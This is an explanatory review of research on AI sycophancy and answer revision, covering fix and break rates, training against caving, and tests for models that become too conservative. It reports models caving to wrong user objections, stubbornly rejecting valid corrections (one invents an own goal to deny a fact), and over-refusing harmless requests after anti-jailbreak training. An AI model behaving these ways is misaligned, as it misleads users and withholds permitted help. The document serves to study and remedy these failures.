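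A more selective version steered the model towards keeping its answer only when a predictor judged the first answer right, and in some runs steered it towards changing the rest. This raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points for Qwen3-4B and 1.0 for Qwen3-8B. With perfect knowledge of which first answers were right, the gains would have been 6.9 and 1.5 points. The main obstacle for Qwen3-4B was therefore identifying its wrong first answers. The predictor's AUROC of 0.81 was too low to choose reliably when to steer.

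To save computing time in the Qwen steering tests, Lee took the model's final answer right after the objection, before it could reason. Fixing wrong answers and caving on right ones seem to be most closely linked in that condition. Lee trained a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal state, which wrong answers it would change. When replies were short, the classifier also helped predict which right answers the model would give up. With 1,024-token replies, it didn't improve on predictions based on the model's confidence alone. Steering might therefore separate the rates of fixing and caving better when a model can reason before answering, but this study doesn't test that for Qwen.

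The study is also limited by having a single author, testing only small models compressed to run on a laptop, and asking only multiple-choice questions. It uses only one objection, which gives the model no new information. Lee also tried a gentler remedy, instructing Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason. With 96-token replies, the caving rate fell only from 7.9% to 7.3%, and the fix rate rose only from 13.4% to 14.2%.

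### Training a model to disregard the user's opinion

Early training against sycophancy taught models that a user's opinion has no bearing on whether a claim is true. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) found that nearly all the Google Flan-PaLM models they tested rejected absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 when asked directly, but tended to accept them when the user claimed to agree.

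The researchers turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true and false claims. They added an invented user who agreed or disagreed with each claim, and trained the models to judge the claim correctly either way. After this training, the larger models rejected the false sums almost every time, whatever the user thought. On questions with no right answer, such as political ones, the models repeated the user's view between 4.7% and 10.0% less often.

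Before training, Wei and colleagues removed every claim that the model misjudged when no opinion was present. They reasoned that a model can't learn to separate truth from opinion on claims it can't judge correctly, and the 62-billion-parameter model did behave erratically without this filter. But the filter leaves only examples that teach the model to keep the verdict it gave when no opinion was present, so even the invented users who were right never corrected a mistake by the model.

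The paper can't show whether the models became stubborn. In the test with sums, the user always endorsed a false sum, so a model that rejected every claim would have scored 100%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test agreement with correct sums, because the models couldn't reliably recognise those even without a user's opinion. The user also gave an opinion before the model answered, so the model had no earlier answer to keep or change.

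Consistency training needs no answer key. Irpan, Turner and colleagues compared two versions of it in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). In the first, the model answers a plain question, and the developers then train it to give the same response when the question includes a remark such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" In the second, they train the model's internal activations on the prompt with the remark to match those on the plain question, over the text the two prompts share.

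The two versions reduced sycophancy about equally well. With the first, Gemma 3 4B avoided the user's wrong suggestion on 74.0% of MMLU questions, up from 62.1%, and its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions stayed at about 66%. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 86.0% to 89.2% but lost about a point of accuracy on ordinary questions. Training the model on its own responses helped preserve its accuracy. When the researchers trained Gemini on older responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

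This paper also tests the model only with users who suggest a wrong answer, so a model that avoided whatever the user named would get a perfect score without losing any accuracy on ordinary questions. Consistency training includes questions that the model gets wrong, which the filtered data of Wei and colleagues leaves out. If users were sometimes right, the same training would teach the model to keep its wrong answer after a user had given the right one.

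Irpan and colleagues warn that their models might learn to ignore too much, and their jailbreak experiments give this worry some support. A jailbreak is a harmful request disguised to get past a model's training. Consistency training cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks against Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%. But on a set of about 100 harmless requests that only looked suspicious, the share that Gemini answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. They expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training would fix this, much as examples where a model should change its answer balance examples where it should keep it. They found the problem because they tested both harmful and harmless requests, but they didn't test sycophancy in both directions.

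The method copies the model's existing behaviour, so it can also spread faults. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites evidence that such training can make existing misalignment worse.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tries to detect the stubbornness that these tests miss. The researchers compare how often a model adopts an answer when a user endorses it and when a source described as reliable does. On half of the questions, the model's first answer is wrong and the endorsed answer is right. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. That difference alone would make Opus look much less sycophantic, but Opus also adopted the reliable source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet.

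If these percentages cover all the questions, a model that accepted every right suggestion and no wrong one would score 50%. Opus would then have refused at least 46% of the reliable source's right answers, while Sonnet would have accepted at least 96% of its wrong ones. The comparison doesn't show that training against sycophancy caused the difference, since the two models differ in many other ways.

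### Training on good and bad persuasion

A more direct remedy is to include training examples in which the user is right. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, generated examples by having two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, discuss trivia questions. At each turn, a model wrote several replies, so each conversation branched into a tree. A model appealed to logic, emotion or credibility when persuading, and followed an instruction to be receptive or resistant when listening.

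Each reply scored a point if its answer was right, plus all the points scored by the replies that followed from it. A reply that only said "I disagree" could therefore score well if it led to right answers later. When two alternative replies gave different answers, the higher-scoring one became the preferred example. The researchers first fine-tuned models on the preferred replies, then used direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. Examples of resisting outnumbered examples of accepting, so the researchers dropped some examples of resisting to balance the two.

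For comparison, they trained other models only to resist or only to accept. They tested all of them on new trivia conversations, half with a right answer under attack from a wrong claim and half with a wrong answer facing a right correction:

| Model | Training | Right answer kept (%) | Right correction accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 27.1 | 59.2 |
| | Accept only | 27.6 | 57.4 |
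| | Resist only | 54.7 | 19.4 |
| | Balanced | 61.7 | 60.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 54.5 | 61.5 |
| | Accept only | 41.7 | 66.2 |
| | Resist only | 50.7 | 13.7 |
| | Balanced | 80.4 | 68.7 |

Training Llama-3.1-8B only to resist objections made it keep twice as many right answers but accept only a third as many right corrections. In one conversation, a model trained this way denied that Martin Peters had scored for England in the 1966 World Cup final. When the other side cited the official match report, the model claimed the goal was an own goal by a German player.

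Balanced training made both Llama models keep more of their right answers and accept more valid corrections. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 72.9% of its right answers but accepted only 59.2% of valid corrections, which is worse than switching at random. After training, it gave up 38.3% and accepted 60.2%, so it switched more often when it was wrong than when it was right, by about 22 points. The gain was less clear for Mistral-7B, which gave up 47.0% of its right answers instead of 74.7%, but also accepted fewer valid corrections, 59.2% instead of 65.6%.

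Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also had an adversary argue for false claims over several rounds. Llama-3.1-70B adopted the false claim 60.8% of the time before training, 22.7% after balanced training, and 15.1% after training only to resist. A test that measures only how often a model gives in would therefore have favoured the version trained only to resist, even though it rejected valid corrections more often than the others.

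They also challenged the models with "I don't think so. Are you sure?" on 1,000 trivia questions. Before balanced training, the challenge lowered Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 73.1% to 40.1%, so the model must have changed at least 45% of its correct answers to wrong ones. After the training, accuracy was 73.2% before the challenge and 73.4% after it. The paper describes this as the end of "flipflopping", but it reports only these accuracy figures. The model may have stopped changing its answers in response to challenges that gave no reason, or it may have corrected about as many answers as it made wrong.

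The probabilities that the trained Llama-3.1-8B assigned to its own answer and to the proposed alternative predicted with about 96% accuracy whether it would switch. How confident each side sounded made no significant difference. The model seems to compare the two answers and choose the more plausible one, even when it hadn't thought of the better answer itself. A bare challenge such as "Are you sure?" offers no second answer to compare, so the model may respond to it differently.

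A model trained this way can also still accept a wrong answer that it finds plausible. The results come mostly from trivia, the subject the models were trained on. The earlier answers in the test conversations were supplied, and the tested model might not have given them itself.

Later results are less encouraging. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) separately measured how often models give in without good reason and how often they change an answer because the user has supplied useful evidence. Across several methods, some used in training and others when the model is in use, reducing the first often reduced the second. The trade-off often remained even when the researchers optimised for both goals. Training on examples of both kinds of objection therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to tell them apart.

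Some developers deliberately use an uneven mixture. *Hearing is Believing? (2026)* describes training data for models that take audio input, with 3,750 examples of misleading feedback and 1,250 that teach the model to accept corrections. The main goal was to reduce caving. Yang and colleagues varied the share of keep examples, and their results suggest that a three-to-one mixture would push a model towards keeping its answers. The model's fix rate therefore needs as much attention as its break rate.

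### What an objection tells the model

An objection without a reason can still be evidence that an answer is wrong, if users object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 80% confidence, and 800 of them are right. If users object to 5% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, they object to 40 right answers and 60 wrong ones, so after an objection the model should be only 40% confident in its answer. In Lee's tests, the user objected to every answer in the same words, so the objection was not evidence and the model's confidence should have stayed the same.

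Other objections give the model more information. A user may say that the answer is wrong, propose another answer, or point to a flaw in the reasoning. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, Chang and Geng (2026) compared several such objections on questions about cause and effect, written so that the answer suggested by a simple correlation is wrong. In some conditions, another model, GPT-4o, wrote a critique after reading the question and the first model's reasoning, but without seeing the right answer. A causal critique might point out that a third factor could explain the correlation, while a general critique had the same form but avoided causal terms.

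The table gives the results for GPT-4 Turbo, based on 170 wrong answers and 49 right ones. The last column is calculated for a model that starts at 87.5% accuracy, as GPT-4 Turbo did, and receives the same objection to every answer.

| Objection | Fix rate (%) | Break rate (%) | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 53.5 | 6.1 | +1.3 |
| Told it was incorrect, no critique | 81.8 | 30.6 | −16.6 |
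| General critique | 34.5 | 0 | +4.3 |
| Causal critique | 55.9 | 0 | +7.0 |
| Causal critique, and told it was incorrect | 84.7 | 10.2 | +1.7 |

Telling the model it was wrong led it to fix many more answers, but also to abandon nearly a third of its correct ones. The causal critique fixed slightly more answers than "Are you sure?" and broke none of the 49 correct answers. With so few cases, the true break rate could still be as high as about 7%, which would cancel most of the gain. A second model supplied the critique, so part of the benefit comes from that model's help.

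The results for GPT-5.2 are much harder to interpret. In an earlier test, Chang and Geng challenged 20 right answers per model with "Are you sure?" GPT-5.2 abandoned four of them, GPT-4 Turbo one, and four other models none. They take this as a sign that stronger models give up right answers more easily, but four out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 44%. In the later test, GPT-5.2 abandoned none of about 49 right answers under the same challenge. Chang and Geng also report break rates of 0.5% and 8% for critiques in the earlier test, which can't come from 20 cases, since each case counts for 5%.

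GPT-5.2's share of wrong first answers also rose from 3.7% to about 99% between the two tests, although the prompt and scoring were the same. Chang and Geng suspect a change on the provider's side and warn against comparing the runs. In the later run, about 1,350 of 1,360 answers were wrong, which leaves only about 10 right ones, so it is also unclear where the 49 right answers came from.

The GPT-4 Turbo results are a reason for developers to vary the objections in the training data as well as the first answers. Both right and wrong first answers should be followed by bare challenges, flat statements that the answer is wrong, and specific criticism, some of it mistaken. The data should also include cases in which the model is wrong and the user proposes a different wrong answer. A model that has learned only to choose between its own answer and the user's will fail in these cases, because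 both answers are wrong and it has to work out a third.

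## Testing whether a trained model has become too conservative

A model that changes fewer answers after training may have become better at recognising right answers, or it may have stopped revising. A low rate of fixing wrong answers doesn't prove that it has stopped revising, because the remaining mistakes may be too hard for the model, its replies may be too short, or the scoring program may be misreading its answers. A developer can check each of these explanations.

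### Recording both rates before and after training

The developer starts by giving the untrained and the trained model the same questions and the same review instruction. Each model reviews its own first answers, and the developer counts the four outcomes and calculates the change rate.

| After training | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Break rate falls, fix rate holds or rises | The model chooses better which answers to change |
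| Both rates fall by about the same proportion | The model revises less often but chooses no better |
| Both rates are close to zero | Collapse to no change |
| Fix rate falls, break rate holds | The model has become worse at fixing, or its remaining mistakes are harder |
| Both rates rise | The model revises more readily |

The fix rate can fall because the model's first answers have improved. Suppose that before training, a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, then fixes 100 of its 400 mistakes without changing any right answers to wrong ones. After training, it gets 90 of those 100 right on the first attempt and fixes the other 10. It still ends with 700 right answers, but its fix rate has dropped from 25% to about 3% because it fixed only 10 of 310 mistakes. Comparing the two versions only on the 310 questions that both got wrong at first shows that the drop comes from better first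 answers, since each version fixes 10 of them.

Measuring how often a model revises its answers before training matters because some models rarely revise to begin with. In *The Calibration Floor*, the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 changed fewer than 1% of their readable answers on most tests, even though they had not been trained against revision. A developer who tested such a model only after training might wrongly conclude that the training had made it reluctant to revise.

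### Separating changed answers from repaired formats

Some apparent fixes and breaks only reflect whether the scoring program could find an answer in the text. To separate these from real changes, *The Calibration Floor* splits the net gain into two parts. One comes from questions on which the program could read both answers, so the answer itself must have changed. The other comes from questions on which it could read only one of them. The two add up exactly to the total, as in these results for Qwen3.5 (all in percentage points):

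| Model and test | Net gain | From changed answers | From readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GSM8K, original prompts | −6.8 | −0.3 | −6.5 |
| 4B, GSM8K, improved prompts | +1.0 | −0.3 | +1.3 |
| 2B, MMLU, improved prompts | +8.0 | −2.3 | +10.3 |
| 4B, MMLU, improved prompts | +10.5 | 0.0 | +10.5 |
| 9B, MMLU, improved prompts | +14.5 | +0.8 | +13.7 |

The 2B model appeared to gain 8 points from reviewing its MMLU answers, but the answers it changed lowered its accuracy overall. In an exploratory test of two much larger models, reviewing also appeared to raise scores, by as much as 27.5 points, but none of the net gain came from changed answers.

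Training can create or remove this effect. If a model learns to state its first answer clearly, its reviews will have fewer unreadable answers to fix, so its measured fix rate will fall, which would look like growing conservatism. The developer should therefore recalculate both rates using only the questions with two readable answers. Those questions aren't a random sample, because whether a question qualifies depends partly on the review, so the developer should also report how many were excluded.

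A short follow-up can show what answer the model was about to give in an unreadable response. The researchers added "Therefore, my final answer is" to the first response and let the model continue for up to 32 tokens. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-4B then gave the right answer in 63.5% of the unreadable cases, compared with 19.2% after a full review. On MMLU, the same model did better with the full review, so reviewing may have helped there.

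In another check, the researchers kept the reasoning from both attempts and forced the model to end each with a valid answer. The 9B model's apparent gain on MMLU shrank from 14.5 points to 5.3. They couldn't tell whether the remaining gain came from real corrections or from the extra prompt for an answer.

### Asking the missed questions afresh

The next test uses questions that the model got wrong both before and after review. The developer asks each question again several times without showing the model its earlier answer. If the model usually gets it right, it could have solved the question but kept its wrong answer. If it never does, the review probably had little chance of correcting the answer.

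A model's most common answer across several attempts is a better guide to whether it can answer a question than a single correct attempt. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts.

The developer also has to sample new answers to the questions where the model kept a right answer. A new answer sampled in the same way as the first is right just as often on average, so replacing every first answer would fix some mistakes, break an equal number of right answers, and leave accuracy unchanged.

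Suppose a trained model first answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and its review fixes 15 answers and breaks 7. The developer then samples eight new answers to each of the 285 questions it still gets wrong and the 693 it kept right. If the most common new answer is right on 75 of the 285 and wrong on 20 of the 693, switching to it on all of these questions would gain a net 55 right answers. The model is too conservative, because it keeps many wrong answers that it could correct. If the counts were 10 and 20 instead, switching would lose a net 10 right answers, so keeping the existing answers would be justified.

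A developer should also read some of the questions the model never gets right, because a mistake in the answer key would make a model look too conservative when it keeps a correct answer.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) provides some evidence that low fix rates can have these different causes. Three models attempted 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. Li then took only the wrong answers and, in separate tests, asked the models to judge whether each solution was correct and to correct it. In another test, the models could check and re-solve a problem in up to three rounds.

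| Model | First accuracy (%) | Wrong answers | Judged wrong (%) | Fixed in one review (%) | Fixed over up to three rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0 | 30 | 56.7 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4 | 168 | 81.5 | 26.8 | 67.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4 | 148 | 10.1 | 29.1 | 60.8 |

With several rounds of review, GPT-3.5 Turbo reached the right answer on about two thirds of its mistakes, so it could have fixed many of the ones it left alone in a single review. DeepSeek-Chat fixed six mistakes with several rounds and five with one, so its low fix rate looks more like inability than reluctance.

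The extra rounds aren't quite the same as asking the question again from scratch, since they included checks of the earlier work. The published score is the best correction rate from any round, which is generous because a user wouldn't know which round to trust. All the answers in the test were wrong to begin with, so we can't tell how many right answers the same process would have made wrong.

### Why an accurate model may fix fewer of its mistakes

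Li uses the term "accuracy-correction paradox" for the most accurate model's low fix rate. The proposed explanation is that stronger models no longer make the mistakes that are easy to repair. A model often corrects an arithmetic slip when it redoes the calculation, but if it has misread the problem, it may well misread it the same way again. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's mistakes and 22% of DeepSeek-Chat's.

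The evidence for the paradox is weak. DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 mistakes, and three more fixes would have brought it level with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 95% interval for its fix rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the other two models' measured rates. The models also classified their own errors, and DeepSeek-Chat's shares of 44%, 33% and 22% can't come from 30 mistakes, though they fit four, three and two out of nine.

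GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku are old models, and the pattern doesn't hold everywhere. In the GSM8K tests of Yang and colleagues, Llama3-70B was much more accurate than Llama3-8B and still fixed a slightly larger share of its mistakes. But a model's fix rate may plausibly fall as it improves because its remaining mistakes are harder, so a developer should rule out that explanation before changing the training.

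The same results show why asking a model to judge its answer is a poor substitute for measuring whether it changes the answer. Claude 3 Haiku judged only 15 of its 148 wrong answers to be wrong, but it fixed 43 when asked to verify and correct them. At least 28 of those 43 were answers it had approved in the separate judging test. It may have solved those problems again without first noticing a mistake.

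GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the opposite pattern, objecting to answers far more often than it fixed them. Some of those objections may reflect a tendency to object to any answer. The test couldn't rule this out because it included no correct answers on which to count false alarms.

Asking a model where it went wrong didn't reliably help. When Li gave GPT-3.5 Turbo its own guess at the faulty step, its fix rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5%, and Claude 3 Haiku's fell from 29.1% to 12.8%. DeepSeek-Chat's fixes rose from five to eight, although the paper describes the hints as harmful to all three models.

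### Hiding who wrote the first answer

A model may be able to correct an answer but leave it alone because the answer is its own. To test this, the developer presents the same first answers once as the model's own earlier responses and once as the work of another person or model, keeping the rest of the review instruction the same.

If the fix rate is much higher when the answer is presented as someone else's, but the break rate is not, the model can recognise these mistakes but doesn't correct them in its own answers. If both rates rise together, the model may only be more likely to change answers presented as someone else's. If training lowers the fix rate equally in both cases, authorship is unlikely to be the cause of the drop.

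*Self-Correction Bench* measures one version of this effect by inserting the same mistakes into either the model's own response or the user's message. The model then either continues its response or replies to the user. The results below are averages for 14 open models without reasoning training. The last column shows the results when "Wait" was added after the mistake in the model's own response.

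| Questions | Mistake in own response: reached right answer (%) | Mistake in user's message: reached right answer (%) | Own response plus "Wait": reached right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple questions | 49.9 | 91.0 | 95.7 |
| GSM8K with inserted errors | 18.3 | 88.1 | 79.6 |
| Harder maths with errors from real model solutions | 20.0 | 62.0 | 50.4 |

The paper defines the blind spot as

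1 − (success on mistakes in own response / success on the same mistakes in the user's message)

A value of 0% means the model corrects mistakes in its own response as often as mistakes in the user's message, and 100% means it never corrects its own. The average was 64.5%. The model solved many of the same problems when the mistake was in the user's message, so it must have been able to correct those mistakes. Adding a single word also led it to make many of the corrections it had missed.

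These figures overstate how many real mistakes a model could fix, because the models hadn't made the inserted mistakes themselves. When three small models received their own uncorrected errors in a user's message, they reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. The models failed to fix most of their real mistakes, whoever appeared to have made them. Some of the successes may have come from having another attempt, so a developer should compare them with the results of asking the question again from scratch.

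The benchmark tests only wrong answers, so it can't measure the break rate, which is how often a model changes a correct answer to a wrong one. About half of the very simple questions ask the model to pick the larger or smaller of two numbers, and a model that always contradicted the user would get all of those right. "Wait" could also lead a model to change correct answers, and in the experiment by Ding and colleagues it broke nearly as many answers as it fixed.

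A model's blind spot can shrink partly because the model gets worse at correcting mistakes in a user's message. After fine-tuning on correction examples, Llama-3.1-8B fixed 36.3% of the GSM8K mistakes in its own responses, up from 1.9%, but its success on the same mistakes in a user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. The blind spot, which is one minus the ratio of the first rate to the second, dropped from 97% to 35%. It would have dropped only to 44% if the second rate had stayed at 65.2%. A developer should therefore look at both success rates as well as their ratio.

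*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) used a set-up closer to an ordinary review. Google's Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt let it change its answer, with the first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". The prompt also described advice from another model, which could agree, disagree or be blank. The researchers made up this other model, so they could choose its answer and its stated accuracy.

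| Condition | First answer visible: changed (%) | First answer hidden: changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all advice | 13.1 | 32.5 |
| Advice disagrees | 39.2 | 85.0 |
| Average, first answer credited to another model | 33.2 | 31.3 |

When the first answer was visible and the advice was blank, Gemma never changed its answer. Showing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the model had received no new information about the question. The effect disappeared when the prompt credited the answer to another model, so it depended on the answer being presented as Gemma's own. GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models from 2024, also kept their answers more often when those answers were visible.

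Gemma could still reject an obvious mistake presented as its own answer, so it wasn't blindly copying. Kumaran and colleagues gave it a very easy task, picking the even number from a pair, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma then changed the answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its real first answer was visible.

The main results measure how often the model changed its answer, so they don't show whether hiding the first answer improved accuracy. The model sampled its answers with some randomness, and a new sample can replace a right answer as easily as a wrong one. A developer who hides the first answer and sees more changes still has to count how many wrong answers became right and how many right answers became wrong before concluding that the model was too reluctant to change its answer.

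### Varying the length of the reply

A short limit on reply length can make a model look too reluctant to change its answers, because it has to answer before it has found its mistake. In Lee's experiment with user objections, a longer limit more than tripled Qwen3-4B's fix rate on MMLU. The developer should run the review at several limits and record both rates and the number of replies that reach the limit at each. If the fix rate rises as fewer replies get cut off, the shorter limits were lowering it.

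Raising the token limit doesn't help a model that ends its response before reaching the limit. On the harder maths problems in *Self-Correction Bench*, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens made almost no difference to most models. DeepSeek-V3's success rate rose from 77.5% to 93.8% on other people's mistakes, but only from 47.5% to 50.9% on mistakes in its own response. The token limit therefore wasn't the main obstacle to DeepSeek-V3 correcting its own text on these problems.

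The first answer and the review need the same length limit for a fair comparison. The wording of the review instruction also matters, because asking for a full new solution uses more of that limit. In *The Calibration Floor*, asking for one turned an apparent gain of more than 10 points on MMLU into a loss of about one point, because reviews reached the limit before stating an answer.

### Repeating the test on easier and harder questions

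One test set can give a misleading picture of how readily a model revises. Stav and colleagues published the four outcomes for several tasks, from which the fix and break rates for DeepSeek V3.1 follow:

| Task | First → second accuracy (%) | Fix rate (%) | Break rate (%) | Break-even accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 78.6 → 92.7 | 68.1 | 0.5 | 99 |
| BBEH, open answers | 35.3 → 47.0 | 21.8 | 6.8 | 76 |
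| BBEH, multiple choice | 39.0 → 42.8 | 11.5 | 8.3 | 58 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 13.5 → 20.0 | 17.3 | 63.0 | 22 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the model abandoned nearly two thirds of its right answers but still became more accurate, because it had so few to lose. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses. The break rate on this test is a rough estimate, because the published figures are consistent with only 27 right answers out of 200 at first. The prompts also differed between tests, since only the SAT test asked for a revision without a written critique first.

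The fix rate on easily checked tasks such as SAT is the most useful one for telling whether a trained model has become too conservative. A rate near zero on these tasks suggests the model is reluctant to change its answers, while a rate that is low only on expert-level questions more likely reflects a lack of ability.

A model that gets 95% of an easy set right at first should change very few of its answers. If it changes equally few on a set where only 40% of its first answers are right, it probably hasn't learned to revise more when its answers are less reliable.

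### Choosing between two checkpoints

Developers save versions of the model, called checkpoints, during training and then choose one. Suppose a cautious checkpoint has a fix rate of 5% and a break rate of 1%, while an active checkpoint has rates of 30% and 6%. Both give the same first answers to 1,000 questions.

| | Cautious checkpoint | Active checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 70% right at first: fixed / broken | 15 / 7 | 90 / 42 |
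| Net change in right answers | +8 | +48 |
| 95% right at first: fixed / broken | 2.5 / 9.5 | 15 / 57 |
| Net change in right answers | −7 | −42 |
| Break-even accuracy | 83.3% | 83.3% |

Both checkpoints have a fix rate five times their break rate, so they break even at the same first-answer accuracy, about 83%, but the active one revises more. At 70% accuracy, the active checkpoint is clearly better, although it breaks six times as many right answers. At 95%, it does six times as much net damage. We therefore can't tell from its higher change rate which checkpoint is better without knowing the accuracy of the first answers.

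The figures at 95% are right only if the rates stay the same, and they may not. If the model reaches 95% because the questions are easier, it may change fewer right answers to wrong ones, and its remaining mistakes may be unusually hard to fix. The developer should measure the rates again on questions like those that users will ask.

The result also depends on how much harm a break does compared with the benefit of a fix. Suppose the model starts at 70% accuracy and a break counts three times as much as a fix. The cautious checkpoint's 7 breaks then count as much as 21 fixes, which leaves a net loss equal to 6 fixes. The active checkpoint's 42 breaks count as much as 126 fixes, which leaves a net loss equal to 36 fixes. The break-even accuracy drops to 62.5% for both. The cautious checkpoint does less harm, but skipping the review would be better than using either.

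A checkpoint with a fix rate of 20% and a break rate of 1% would beat both checkpoints in every case. It would gain a net 53 correct answers at 70% accuracy and roughly break even at 95%. With breaks weighted more heavily, it would still come out 39 ahead at 70%. It fixes fewer mistakes than the active checkpoint but is much better at choosing which answers to change.

Measuring small differences reliably requires a large test set. With 15 fixes and 7 breaks, the cautious checkpoint's gain of 8 has a 95% margin of error of about 9, so it might not be a real gain. The active checkpoint's gain of 48 has a margin of about 22. If the checkpoints also differ in their first answers, the developer should compare final accuracy too.

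### From symptom to remedy

A model can be too conservative for several reasons at once, so it makes sense to change one thing at a time and measure both rates after each change.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fix rate drops when unreadable answers are left out | Format repair counted as correction | Improve the prompts and rescore |
| Fix rate falls while first answers improve and final accuracy holds | Easy corrections have moved into the first answers | None needed |
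| Both rates are near zero, but new attempts are often right | Collapse to no change | Two-stage reinforcement learning |
| Both rates have fallen by a similar proportion | Too many keep examples, or too large a penalty for breaks | Fewer keep examples or a smaller penalty |
| Missed questions stay wrong when asked afresh | Lack of ability | Better problem-solving or outside feedback |
| The model fixes stored old mistakes but not its current ones | Distribution shift | Fresh examples from the current model |
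| The model fixes mistakes credited to others but not its own | Too few examples of correcting its own text | Training on its own corrected mistakes |
| The model's check approves nearly every answer | Rewards that favour approval | A different threshold or more wrong answers in training |
| Fix rate rises when replies can be longer | Tight length limit or length penalty | More room for the review |
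| The model rejects valid corrections from users | Training only on mistaken objections | Examples in which the user is right |
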